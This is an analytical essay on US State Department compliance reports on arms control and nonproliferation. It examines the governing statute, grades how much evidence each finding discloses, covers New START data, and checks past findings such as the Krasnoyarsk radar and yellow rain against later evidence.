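# Public national compliance reports and what they tell third states

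## What are public compliance reports, and who writes them?

A public compliance report gives a government's own judgment on whether other states are keeping their agreements. The best known is the US State Department's annual assessment of how the United States and other governments have carried out their agreements on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament. Congress asked for the report and is its intended reader. But the main text is unclassified and the department usually releases it, so foreign ministries, journalists and researchers read it too.

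Those outside readers include third states, which are not party to a bilateral agreement but feel the effects if one side breaks it. Agreements between two powers have tended to leave third states with little information, because the parties exchange data and argue over disputes in private. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987) described "extensive exchanges" with Moscow over the SALT agreements, which limited the two sides' strategic weapons. Those exchanges took place in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body that met in private. Governments such as Indonesia's and Brazil's had no seat there. Their assurance, or justified confidence that both parties were complying, depended largely on what one of the parties chose to publish. If the United States and China reach an arrangement on AI, most governments will be in the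 same position unless the two drafters make some provision for them.

A few third states can monitor compliance themselves. Arms control treaties call a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic stations, "national technical means", and some treaties give these tools legal protection. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted where each side could place large radars but exempted radars that served as national technical means. Moscow claimed that exemption for its radar near Krasnoyarsk, and Reagan rejected the claim. Most governments have no comparable tools and must rely on other governments' national assessments. A national assessment is a judgment on another state's conduct that a government reaches by itself and publishes. Governments usually withhold some of the evidence for these judgments, because the details could expose their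 sources and methods (the people, sensors and techniques behind the intelligence).

### Violations, concerns and adherence

The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defines its terms at the front. A violation is any act or omission by a party to an international agreement that the United States has determined to be contrary to that party's obligations. The department uses "violation" and "compliance" only for legally binding agreements, and "adherence" for political commitments, which are not legally binding. When officials have reason to believe that a state broke a commitment, but doubt about the law or the facts prevents a determination, they record a compliance concern, or an adherence concern if the commitment is political.

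| | Legally binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The US has reached a determination | Violation (or "non-compliance") | Non-adherence |
| The US suspects a breach, but legal or factual doubt remains | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |

The department's entry on North Korea contains both kinds of finding. It finds that North Korea was in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and remains in violation of its safeguards obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also finds that North Korea is not adhering to three political texts: the Agreed Framework of 1994, the Six-Party joint statement of 2005 and the Singapore summit statement of 2018.

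The lower row of the table includes different kinds of concern. Officials may know what happened but disagree about what the treaty forbids, or the rule may be clear but the evidence thin. Better satellite pictures would help an outsider only in the second case.

Officials in the 1980s distinguished more degrees of certainty. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret order of early 1987 that fixed the findings for that year's report, called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation outright. It concluded that the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the ABM Treaty by testing air-defence components alongside anti-missile ones. It called mobile anti-missile components a "potential violation" and the rapid reloading of launchers "an ambiguous situation", and found the evidence on the anti-missile abilities of newer air-defence systems insufficient for any judgment. The present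 scheme would classify everything from ambiguity to high probability as a concern, so readers have to judge the strength of the suspicion from the text of the entry.

In *Annual Compliance Report*, a critique for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring and Dodge (2012) called that year's compliance report "an exercise in ambiguity" and urged Congress to demand a more thorough analysis. They also conceded that the ambiguity showed how hard it is to judge other countries' compliance, which seems right. Reports limited to firm verdicts would push officials to overclaim or keep quiet.

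The State Department also leaves out findings "that relate solely to potential future compliance". The 1987 directive warned that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a missile defence of its whole territory. The report would now omit a warning like that if it were based on nothing the accused state had already done, so it will not give third states early notice of a planned breach.

### What the statute requires

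The legal basis is section 2593a in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. By 15 April each year the President must submit the report to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of both chambers. The Secretary of State prepares it and must obtain the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence (the text still names the Director of Central Intelligence, but a later law transfers the reference). The Secretary must also consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. As the statute is worded, the intelligence chief can block a text he or she disputes, while the Pentagon can only object.

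The report to Congress must cover US objectives, the state of negotiations, and the conduct of the United States and other nations. It reviews other nations' conduct under all arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament agreements or commitments in which the United States takes part, but not under any others. Wherever a compliance question exists, the report must describe the issue and the efforts to settle it with the other state, assess any damage to US interests, and recommend a response.

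The sixth item on the list of contents is the most useful clause for outsiders. It calls for a specific identification of "each and every question" about other countries' compliance with their agreements with the United States, "to the maximum extent practicable in unclassified form". The first part would give third states a complete list of open disputes, but the qualification lets officials shorten it. If naming a question in public would expose a source, they can move it to a classified annex, which only Congress receives. The law requires that the intelligence agencies' information, analysis and conclusions on possible noncompliance reach Congress in detail, "at least in classified annexes". The State Department warns in its 2025 edition that some findings and concerns may appear only in annexes at the SECRET or TOP SECRET level, so a country's absence from the public text does not mean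 that the United States has no concerns about its compliance.

Under another rule, once a significant question has appeared in a report from 1995 or later, every following report must discuss it until the matter is resolved and the administration has explained the resolution in detail to the committees. In the 2025 edition, for example, the department finds that the evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT in 2024, and it reports no new concerns and offers no new analysis. Burma still has an entry because Washington wants to know about its past nuclear work, and the entry refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details. This continuity is valuable to outsiders because a change of wording from one year to the next can be informative in itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) tracks such changes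 by presenting a selection of the major passages that were new since 2018. However, the rule does not say that the continuing discussion must be public, so an entry that disappears may have moved to an annex.

When a state is out of full compliance with its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States in two consecutive reports, the President must add an assessment of what would compensate for the violations. If the President misses the 15 April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send the same committees a substitute by 15 June. This is a detailed assessment of other nations' adherence, unclassified but with a secret annex if necessary. On a strict reading, the duty applies even if the President's report is only one day late. The substitute would differ in ways that matter to third states, because it would come from the intelligence community alone, without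 the State Department's diplomats and lawyers, and need not contain any judgment on the United States. Congress also qualified it from the outset with a reference to protecting classified information and sources and methods.

A separate law of December 2014 covers cases that the annual report misses. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress*, the Secretary of Defense must alert the President after finding substantial reason to believe that a foreign activity threatens US security, may be inconsistent with a treaty and is not in the latest report. The President then refers the case to the Secretary of State for an interagency review. The results go to Congress within 60 days, but the law does not require sending them to anyone else.

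The same holds for the annual report. The statute requires an unclassified text and names the committees to which the President must send it, but nothing in the section requires anyone to publish it. Third states can read it because it is customarily published.

### Who does the work

The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability leads the work within the State Department, according to both the 2025 edition and the previous year's (State Department 2024). It provides policy advice and legal expertise, and relies on the intelligence community for the underlying facts. The State Department says its judgments draw on the precise language of the obligation, secret intelligence, findings from inspections and other cooperative measures, open sources, diplomatic exchanges, and any defence the accused state has offered.

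Everyone who signs off on the report works for the US government. The process has no step for corroboration by a body that did not rely on the accusing state's evidence, although the authors can cite such corroboration where it exists. It does have an internal check, because lawyers interpret the treaty and separate analysts supply the facts.

That check may not always work. *State Dept Misses Congressional Deadline to Explain Iran Report Discrepancies*, a short item on the partisan news site Antiwar.com, reports that intelligence officials called the Iran section of a mid-April edition, evidently that of 2019, "skewed". It says the department then missed a deadline to explain the discrepancies to several congressional committees. The site is a weak source and the complaint is anonymous. If the account is accurate, though, the intelligence chief's formal concurrence did not mean that the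 analysts agreed.

The State Department bureau responsible for the report has changed its name several times. In 2010 it was the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. A decade later, the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance released the report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March 2026 in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that a reorganisation in July 2025 had merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno said that the two old bureaus "were often at odds with each other" and that their functions were now aligned.

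The merged bureau presumably inherits the report. It also negotiates civil nuclear cooperation agreements, which DiNanno praised as lucrative for American industry, and seeks new arms control talks with other nuclear powers. Officials who want an agreement with a government have some reason to criticize it less in the report, so having two bureaus at odds with each other had some advantage for outsiders.

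### From Reagan's reports to the present law

The series began with reports on Soviet noncompliance, which Reagan sent to Congress at its request in January 1984 and in February and December 1985. Congress also received one from an independent advisory committee. In 1985 Congress wrote the practice into law with two acts. The first, in August, called for reports on adherence to arms control agreements in general, and the second, in November, called for an annual presidential report on the Soviet Union.

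From early on the reports had a public version and a classified one, and the 1987 directive shows how the White House divided the material between them. The public version left out any issue that American diplomats had not already raised with Moscow. The classified version covered everything the responsible committee had analysed and was the basis for briefings to Congress and allies. Allies could therefore learn about the fuller text, while other foreign readers had only the public one.

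The directive also states openly that briefings for the public, Congress and the allies were meant to build knowledge of Soviet conduct, keep up pressure on Moscow, win support for American responses and draw attention to the need for better verification. The findings' first authors therefore wanted to persuade as well as to inform, though that does not make the findings false.

The end of the Cold War made the Soviet report obsolete, and Congress repealed the requirement for it in December 1993. In April 1994 Congress replaced the general report requirement with the predecessor of the present section. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate body, still wrote the report. In 1999 Congress folded the agency into the State Department, and the Secretary of State took over the drafting. The intelligence chief, until then one of several officials the director had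 to consult, gained the right to concur.

Later in 1999 Congress added the "each and every question" clause and the rule that unresolved issues stay in the report, and extended the assessment to political commitments. In 2002 it moved the deadline from 31 January to 15 April. A 2013 amendment added a yearly briefing for the committees, which Congress replaced with the substitute report in November 2015. Over these two decades lawmakers mostly added duties, each of which served their own need for information, and foreign readers benefited where the new material was unclassified.

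### Late editions, and the question of 2026

The executive branch has often missed the deadline. No edition seems to have appeared between those of 2005 and 2010, which the 2025 edition cites for the older history of North Korea's violations. The 2010 edition is dated 29 July, and the 2012 edition came out in August. The 2014 edition, in which the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, came out in July, three months after the deadline.

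The reports became more punctual after Congress created the substitute report. The 2019 edition appeared in mid-April, and the State Department's 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions are all dated April. The amendment may have helped, since a Secretary of State would not want the intelligence chief to publish in his place, but the sequence alone does not prove it. The 2020 edition was a partial exception. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, noted in mid-April that the administration had released an "Executive Summary of Findings". The fuller document followed later, so outsiders who relied on the April text had the conclusions without the reasoning.

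The April 2025 edition appears to be the latest public one. Neither a 2026 edition nor the substitute that the Director of National Intelligence would have owed Congress by 15 June 2026 has been found. The report is still required, since the 15 April deadline remains in a copy of the U.S. Code that includes laws from the current Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), an overview for lawmakers updated in November 2026, lists that year's hearings and policy statements on nuclear arms but mentions neither document. Its subject is narrower than compliance, so the omission is only weak evidence that they were not issued.

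Several explanations fit these facts. The administration may have missed the deadline, sent the committees an unclassified report without releasing it, which the statute allows, or published a report that attracted little notice. The department's record on a related duty makes lateness plausible. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department reported nearly a third of certain international commitments to Congress late between October 2023 and March 2025, and that it consistently missed the deadline for publishing them. Members of Congress can ask the department what happened to the 2026 report, but a third state has no such standing and cannot tell which explanation is correct until someone publishes the text.

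### The United States judges itself

The statute also requires an assessment of American conduct, including any substantive questions raised during the year and any corrective action. These assessments have long found the United States in compliance. In January 1986, Reagan (1986) told Congress that the United States had kept, and was still keeping, its treaties and political commitments. The State Department's 2025 edition finds that the United States continued in 2024 to comply with all its obligations under arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament agreements.

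The department adds that whenever other countries formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States reviewed the matter carefully "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". It does not say which countries raised concerns, what the concerns were, how many there were, or who decided which were legitimate.

The self-assessment is more useful to outsiders for some treaties than for others. On chemical weapons, the department reports that the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in the summer of 2023, and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international inspectorate, verified the destruction. A third state can therefore check that claim with the OPCW instead of relying on the United States.

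New START, the bilateral treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, had no such inspectorate. The department found that American activities in 2024 were consistent with the treaty, "subject to the lawful countermeasures" that the United States had adopted in 2023 in response to Russian violations. Under those countermeasures, the United States withheld its twice-yearly data updates, notifications and missile-launch telemetry, and stopped facilitating Russian inspections on its territory. The department maintained that these steps were lawful and reversible, and that the United States still kept within the treaty's central limits on forces. Governments outside the treaty had Washington's word for that last claim, in a year when Russian inspectors could not visit to check it.

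## How much evidence do the reports disclose?

The State Department gives a verdict or raises a concern in almost every country entry, but the amount of evidence it publishes varies greatly. In the April 2025 edition, a reader can trace the finding on Iran's nuclear safeguards to published work by international inspectors. The same edition gives little evidence for its finding that North Korea has a biological weapons programme. A third state deciding how far to rely on a finding needs to know how much published evidence supports it.

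### A five-step scale

The disclosure level of a finding is the amount of its evidence that the public can see. It has five steps:

1. **The finding alone.** Officials announce a violation or a concern and give no supporting facts.
2. **The conduct in general terms.** They name the kind of activity, such as military research on toxins, but not where or when it took place.
3. **Specific places, dates or equipment.** Outsiders have something to look for, such as a named institute.
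4. **Data or images that outsiders can test.** A skilled reader can repeat the analysis and may reach a different answer.
5. **Evidence published by an independent body.** An inspectorate, for example, has done its own work and made it public, which gives outsiders corroboration as well as detail.

The grade applies only to evidence for the disputed conduct, so a long account of a treaty's history does not raise it. It also counts only evidence that readers can check, since outsiders cannot know whether excellent intelligence supports a bare assertion.

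### What each part of an entry reveals

Most country entries in the State Department's 2025 edition follow a four-part template: the finding, the conduct that led to it, an analysis, and the efforts to resolve the matter.

The finding states the verdict in a few sentences and on its own would rate only level 1. Nearly all the evidence is in the part on conduct, which runs to several pages with footnotes for Iran's nuclear programme and to a paragraph or two for some other countries.

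The analysis applies the rule to the facts, and is strongest when the rule is precise. Armenia's entry concerns the Vienna Document, a political commitment under which European, North American and Central Asian states exchange military information. The department cites the paragraphs that require annual data by 15 December and notes that Armenia missed the date in 2023 and 2024. The analysis is much weaker in the biological weapons entries. In the entry on North Korea, it consists of one sentence declaring a violation, followed by quotations from the treaty.

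The last part covers diplomacy and shows whether Washington put its case to the accused state. The department reports no discussions in 2024 with either Russia or Iran about biological weapons. It also reports American sanctions on three Russian government entities and four companies connected with chemical and biological weapons work. The entry doesn't name them, but sanctions notices identify their targets, so a reader can find some leads there.

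Several chapters also repeat the warning about classified annexes, but a foreign reader cannot tell from it whether the annexes contain anything more about a particular country.

### Ten findings, graded

The first nine findings below come from the 2025 edition. The last comes from the 2018 edition of the separate chemical weapons report.

| Finding | Verdict | Words from the entry | What outsiders can check | Level |
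|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, nuclear safeguards | Violation | "had not provided adequate explanation" | Inspectors' samples and accounts | 5 |
| Syria, nuclear safeguards | Violation | "very likely a nuclear reactor" | Inspectors' technical finding on the al-Kibar site | 5 |
| Uzbekistan, Vienna Document | Non-adherence | "did not notify any major military exercises" | Name, place and dates of an exercise | 3 |
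| Russia, biological weapons | Violation | "extensively modernizing Soviet-era biological warfare infrastructure" | A named institute and its building works | 3 |
| China, past biological weapons programme | Concern | "two facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao" | Two historical sites, gaps in declarations | 3 |
| China, current toxin research | Concern | "potential BW applications" | A field of research | 2 |
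| Iran, biological weapons | Concern | "dual-use activities" | A type of institution and a field of research | 2 |
| North Korea, biological weapons | Violation | "dedicated, national-level offensive BW program" | Almost nothing about the programme itself | 1 |
| Russia, past nuclear tests | Concern | "previous reports have assessed" | A reference to older editions | 1 |
| Russia, nerve agent attack in Britain | Non-compliance | "use of a military-grade nerve agent" | Date, country and type of weapon | 3 |

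The Iranian safeguards finding has the best public support. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found man-made uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin, two undeclared sites in Iran. They also reported a discrepancy of about 30 kilograms of natural uranium, which the measurement errors Iran cited could not explain. Iran has also withheld early design information on new facilities. It says it has suspended the rule that requires this information, but the agency maintains that Iran cannot do so unilaterally. The department also quotes Iran's denials. The finding of a violation is the United States' own legal conclusion, but a third state can use the same facts to form its own view.

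The entry also contains a reassuring judgment, that Iran "did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024", but there is much less public evidence for it. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 5,807 kilograms of enriched uranium in October 2024, including 182 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. These figures help outsiders estimate how quickly Iran could build a weapon, but they cannot show that it had not built one. The agency's director said he could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. Outsiders presumably depend on American intelligence for the finding that Iran had not built a weapon.

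China's entry makes two claims with different support. The department says that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and names Beijing and Lingbao as its production sites. It also says that China has never mentioned either site in the declarations it has filed every year since 1989 under the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone with the declarations can check that omission. It shows that China's reporting is incomplete, but does not show whether China kept any weapons. The department concedes that it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the programme.

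The department says that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions did toxin research with possible weapons uses. It mentions marine toxins but names no institution, project or publication. It also judges that China "probably is capable" of using public AI tools to advance this kind of work. This claim is only about ability and would be true of many countries.

The North Korean entry reaches a firmer verdict on less evidence. The department lists capabilities such as growing bacteria and viruses, editing genes and, probably, spreading agents with sprayers or poison pens. Its sources for the gene editing claim include North Korea's academy of sciences. None of these capabilities establishes that a weapons programme exists, and the entry names no laboratory, military unit or particular agent.

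For Russia's biological programme, the department names the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiyev Posad and reports that renovations continued there in 2024. Outsiders can look for building work in commercial satellite images, but they cannot see its purpose. The department writes only that the modernised infrastructure "could support" an offensive programme.

Readers who want the evidence behind the finding on Russian nuclear tests have to consult older editions, which may not contain it either. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and Russia limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons and notify each other of them. The 2025 edition records no new developments and repeats earlier assessments that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, which involve a self-sustaining chain reaction, without notification. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS),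 a research group that follows nuclear forces, found no evidence for the charge in the 2020 edition, only a reference to a classified annex. In that edition the department also admitted that it did not know "how many, if any" such experiments Russia had conducted in 2019.

Some of the most specific entries concern the smallest breaches. Uzbekistan hosted an exercise with India at Termez from 15 to 28 April 2024 without notifying the other Vienna Document states. The Kyrgyz Republic failed to give notice of three exercises, which the department identifies by name using press releases from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance. A foreign ministry could verify these cases quickly, though it would rarely need to.

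Disclosure seems to depend mainly on where the information came from. The department repeated facts from inspectors or press releases in detail, but wrote in general terms when the facts probably came from secret intelligence. None of the ten findings is at level 4, because the main text of the 2025 edition offers no American satellite image, seismic record or laboratory result. Its two best-supported findings are graded as they are because of the IAEA's work, which third states could consult without the compliance report. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so outsiders have more need of national assessments in that area but receive less evidence with them.

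### Chemical weapons

The 2025 edition leaves chemical weapons to an appended report. The Senate required that report as a condition of approving the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and asked for it each 1 January. The 2022 and 2024 editions of the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* are both dated April and cover the previous year.

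In an earlier edition, the U.S. State Department (2018) certified that Russia was non-compliant because of the nerve agent attack on two people in Britain on 4 March 2018. The certification gives the date, the country and the type of weapon, which is enough for level 3. The public version refers readers to a classified version for more and does not explain how American officials connected the attack to Russia.

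American statements on Ukraine show how one accusation can combine two disclosure levels. In July 2025 the United States (2025) told the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, that the organisation had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front lines. It also accused Russia of using chemical munitions, including the agent chloropicrin. In a later statement the United States cited analysis by its own laboratories and noted that Germany and the Netherlands had reached the same conclusion. An independent body therefore supports the claim that the agents were present, which puts that claim at level 5. But to judge who used them, a third state would need to know how each government identified the user. Agreement among the three governments is weaker corroboration if they shared their evidence.

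### How the editions differ

Spring and Dodge, the Heritage Foundation critics, say the 2005 edition was about three times as long as the 2012 edition, and they recommended the 2005 edition as the standard for later reports. Length is a poor measure of disclosure, since an edition can grow by adding countries or legal argument, but a cut of that size still removes a good deal of context. By 2025 the department was regularly referring readers to previous years' reports for the history of a case, so a government that wants to follow a dispute needs the whole series.

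The 2019 edition profiled more countries in its chapter on biological weapons. The previous year's chapter had profiled only Russia, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted in comparing the two. Outsiders now had at least a stated position on the added countries, which is useful even when the evidence is thin. One version of the 2019 edition is dated April, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* cites another from August for concerns about Chinese nuclear testing, so a reader comparing years has to check which version a quotation comes from.

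The 2020 executive summary would presumably rate little above level 1. The full edition had seven pages on Iran's nuclear activities and a new three-and-a-half-page section on the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the promises Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 to reduce their shorter-range nuclear weapons. The department charged that Russia had kept warheads for its ground forces, and named two missile types, the SS-21 and SS-26, as able to carry them. That charge would rate level 3, and it concerned promises that the two sides had no agreed way to verify.

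The State Department's 2023 edition still had a chapter on these initiatives, directly after New START. The 2024 table of contents goes straight from New START to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as does the 2025 edition, which has no chapter on the initiatives. The 2025 text does not explain whether Washington settled the matter, dropped it or moved it to an annex. Outsiders who relied on the chapter lost their only regular official statement on the subject.

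The biological weapons finding on Russia, by contrast, became firmer. According to Spring and Dodge, the department said in 2012 that it was "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. By 2025 it had determined that Russia maintained an offensive programme. Much of the reason presumably remains secret, because the building work at Sergiyev Posad cannot explain so large a change by itself.

### New START and its published totals

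New START gave third states their most regular data on a bilateral agreement. From February 2018, the treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, and the State Department published the totals. Russia declared its own numbers, which American inspectors could check through up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

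The last published totals for Russia, for 1 September 2022, were 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. Outsiders could compare these totals with the limits. Analysts also used to work backwards from them to estimate how Russia distributed its warheads, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) explains. The 2022 figures average just under three warheads per launcher, and any estimates for individual missile types have to add up to the declared total. An analyst who uses other sources to count missiles can therefore test the declaration for consistency, which puts the totals at level 4. The totals were also evidence of compliance, whereas most of the compliance report concerns suspected breaches.

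The Senate also asked for an annual implementation report. The 2024 edition (U.S. State Department, 2025) covers the subjects the Senate listed, starting with each side's reductions. These reports give Washington's judgment on the Russian numbers, and their wording shows how much that judgment depended on access.

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing to resume them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The department judged that Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022. However, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, quotes the department as "unable to make a determination" that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout the year. Russia had declared a total only one warhead below the limit, so even a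 small error would have mattered legally. The department added that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant.

Russia then suspended its part in the treaty. It gave formal notice on 28 February 2023 and stopped the data exchanges, but promised to respect the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Two years later the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number", in a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The passage does not estimate the total or explain the method, so outsiders had only a general description, at level 2, instead of the figure they could previously test.

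The loss of data also made it harder to settle arguments about the judgments. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, complained that "implausibly confident proclamations" delay tougher action against Russia, and cited the department's findings of continuing violations. With up-to-date totals, readers could have tested at least part of the dispute.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty lapsed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The published totals had been available because both parties agreed to exchange data, and the United States could not produce an equivalent alone once Russia stopped.

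### Too little evidence, or too few verdicts?

FAS criticised the 2020 edition for lacking "actual evidence for some of its claims", especially on nuclear testing. It also objected to what the department had left out. Such omissions can make an entry misleading even if every stated fact is correct. The new section on the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives mentioned only in passing that Russia had kept some of its promises, and omitted an American plan for a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, which FAS considered contrary to Washington's own pledge.

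The department comes closest to saying how much evidence it discloses in the introduction to the 2025 edition, where it says it "recounts as much information as possible at the unclassified level". It does not explain the limit, but the usual argument is that publication endangers sources and methods, and it is a serious one. If officials named a secret North Korean laboratory, they would reveal that they knew about it, and North Korea could move the work or look for the informant.

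The need for secrecy does not justify every gap. In the entry on Iran's biological activities, the department refers to "open source reports" about research at universities linked to the military, but gives no titles, authors or dates. Citing public articles would rarely expose a source, and would let outsiders read the evidence for themselves. The same edition has footnotes on Iran's nuclear programme, so the format allows citations. It is also hard to justify on grounds of secrecy the omission of the American cruise missile plan, which FAS had found in a public policy document.

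Spring and Dodge complained instead that the 2012 edition reached very few firm conclusions. They also found gaps. A senior Pentagon official had told a member of Congress that the report would contain more on Russian help for Iran's missile programme, but Spring and Dodge found nothing about it in the text. He may have meant the classified version, in which case the need to protect sources and methods could explain why the public text omits it.

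Secrecy is a weaker answer to Spring and Dodge's main complaint, because a report can give a firm verdict without revealing any evidence. The 2025 entry on North Korea would meet much of Heritage's demand for clarity but almost none of FAS's demand for proof. The entry on China's past programme does the reverse, naming sites but making no determination. Spring and Dodge suggested that the United States may have lacked the satellites, sensors and other intelligence resources to decide more cases. They cited Paula DeSutter, a former head of the State Department's verification bureau, who in 2010 called the country's technical monitoring system "broken". If they were right, the classified annexes would not have settled those cases either.

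## How often have the published judgments proved right?

Only a few American findings can be checked against later evidence, and their record is mixed. The clearest cases are four claims about the Soviet Union in Reagan's first report, of January 1984. The claims that it had built an illegal radar and kept a secret biological weapons programme turned out to be right. Later evidence counted against the claims that it had taken part in toxin attacks in Asia and had probably tested nuclear weapons above an agreed limit. Senator McClure (1984), in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, had the unclassified findings printed in the Congressional Record, next to a much longer list of his own.

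| Claim | Wording in January 1984 | What emerged later | Time from the 1984 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty | "almost certainly" a violation | Moscow admitted it in 1989 | Nearly six years |
| Moscow kept an offensive biological weapons programme | Violation, with no hedge | Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992 | About eight years |
| Moscow was involved in toxin attacks in Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan | Violation, with no hedge | Scientists traced the "yellow rain" to bees | No official verdict |
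| Several Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons | "likely violation" | Better measurements pointed to compliance | About six years |

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Under the ABM Treaty, each side could place early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Large radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so a country that already had them inland would have a head start on defending its whole territory. The Soviet government said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed radars of that kind anywhere.

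The finding of January 1984 rested on the radar's "siting, orientation, and capability". Anyone with a good satellite picture could check the first two. Time's *A report on arms infractions*, published later that year, reported that the radar stood 500 miles inland and pointed across Siberia. By 1985 officials had dropped the word "almost" and called the radar a violation. In 1987 Reagan also argued that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet screen for detecting missiles, which a radar built to track satellites would not need to do.

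*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a senior State Department official's review of the reports since 1984, describes how the case ended. The United States told Moscow it would conclude no new treaty on strategic or space weapons until the Soviets dealt with the radar. The Soviet government let a congressional delegation visit sites connected with the dispute. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar was "a clear violation", and by the 1991 report the Soviets had begun to dismantle it.

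An admission by the accused state is about the strongest confirmation possible, but Shevardnadze's statement covered only the radar. It did not confirm Reagan's broader claim in 1987 that the radar and four other findings on missile defence were a sign that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" to defend its whole territory.

### The biological weapons programme and Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States concluded that the disease had come from a biological weapons facility.

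The 1984 report gave outsiders almost no basis for judging the wider charge. It stated that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive biological warfare programme, but named no site, agent or organisation. McClure's own list mentioned Sverdlovsk and eight expanded facilities, but gave no source for either. Three years later Reagan cited continued activity at "suspect" facilities and reports of research on new kinds of agents. This would still rate no higher than level 2 on the disclosure scale.

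The charge was nevertheless correct. In 1992, 13 years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused it. Ford records that Russia also acknowledged inheriting an offensive programme from the Soviet Union. Outsiders waited two more years for independent evidence they could examine. In 1994 a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, published a map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military microbiology facility, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line.

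That confirms the Soviet programme, but not every later finding about Russia. The 2005 compliance report stated that Russia was continuing an offensive programme. In 2010 officials wrote that they had no indications of a forbidden purpose in Russian research during the reporting period, and that it was unclear whether Russia had disposed of what it inherited. Later editions have again stated that Russia has an offensive programme. Nobody outside the governments concerned has been able to establish which of these judgments was correct.

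### Yellow rain

The 1984 report made a second charge in the same sentence as its correct one about the weapons programme. It accused the Soviet Union of involvement in producing, supplying and using toxins in Laos, Kampuchea (now Cambodia) and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos and Kampuchea had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by sickness and death. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that a plant sample from the region contained trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds.

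Here the government had published a good deal of evidence, including laboratory results and refugees' accounts, so outside scientists could examine it, and they found serious problems. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins in further samples. Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were full of pollen and matched the droppings of wild Asian honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers and defecate in flight, producing a shower of yellow drops.

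The official finding did not change. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive since declassified, recorded no confirmed attacks that year under "our strict standards of evidence", but concluded that there was no reason to amend the earlier finding. By 1987 several more studies had produced "no positive results", and Reagan again saw no basis for amending it. This reasoning is weak because, although a lack of new attacks might only mean that the attacks had stopped, officials did not say whether the old samples would have met the standards they were now applying.

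The bees explain the yellow spots, but not necessarily every illness that refugees described. Some analysts still defend the charge, and the United States has not formally withdrawn it. Ford quotes the charge from the 1984 report and does not discuss it again.

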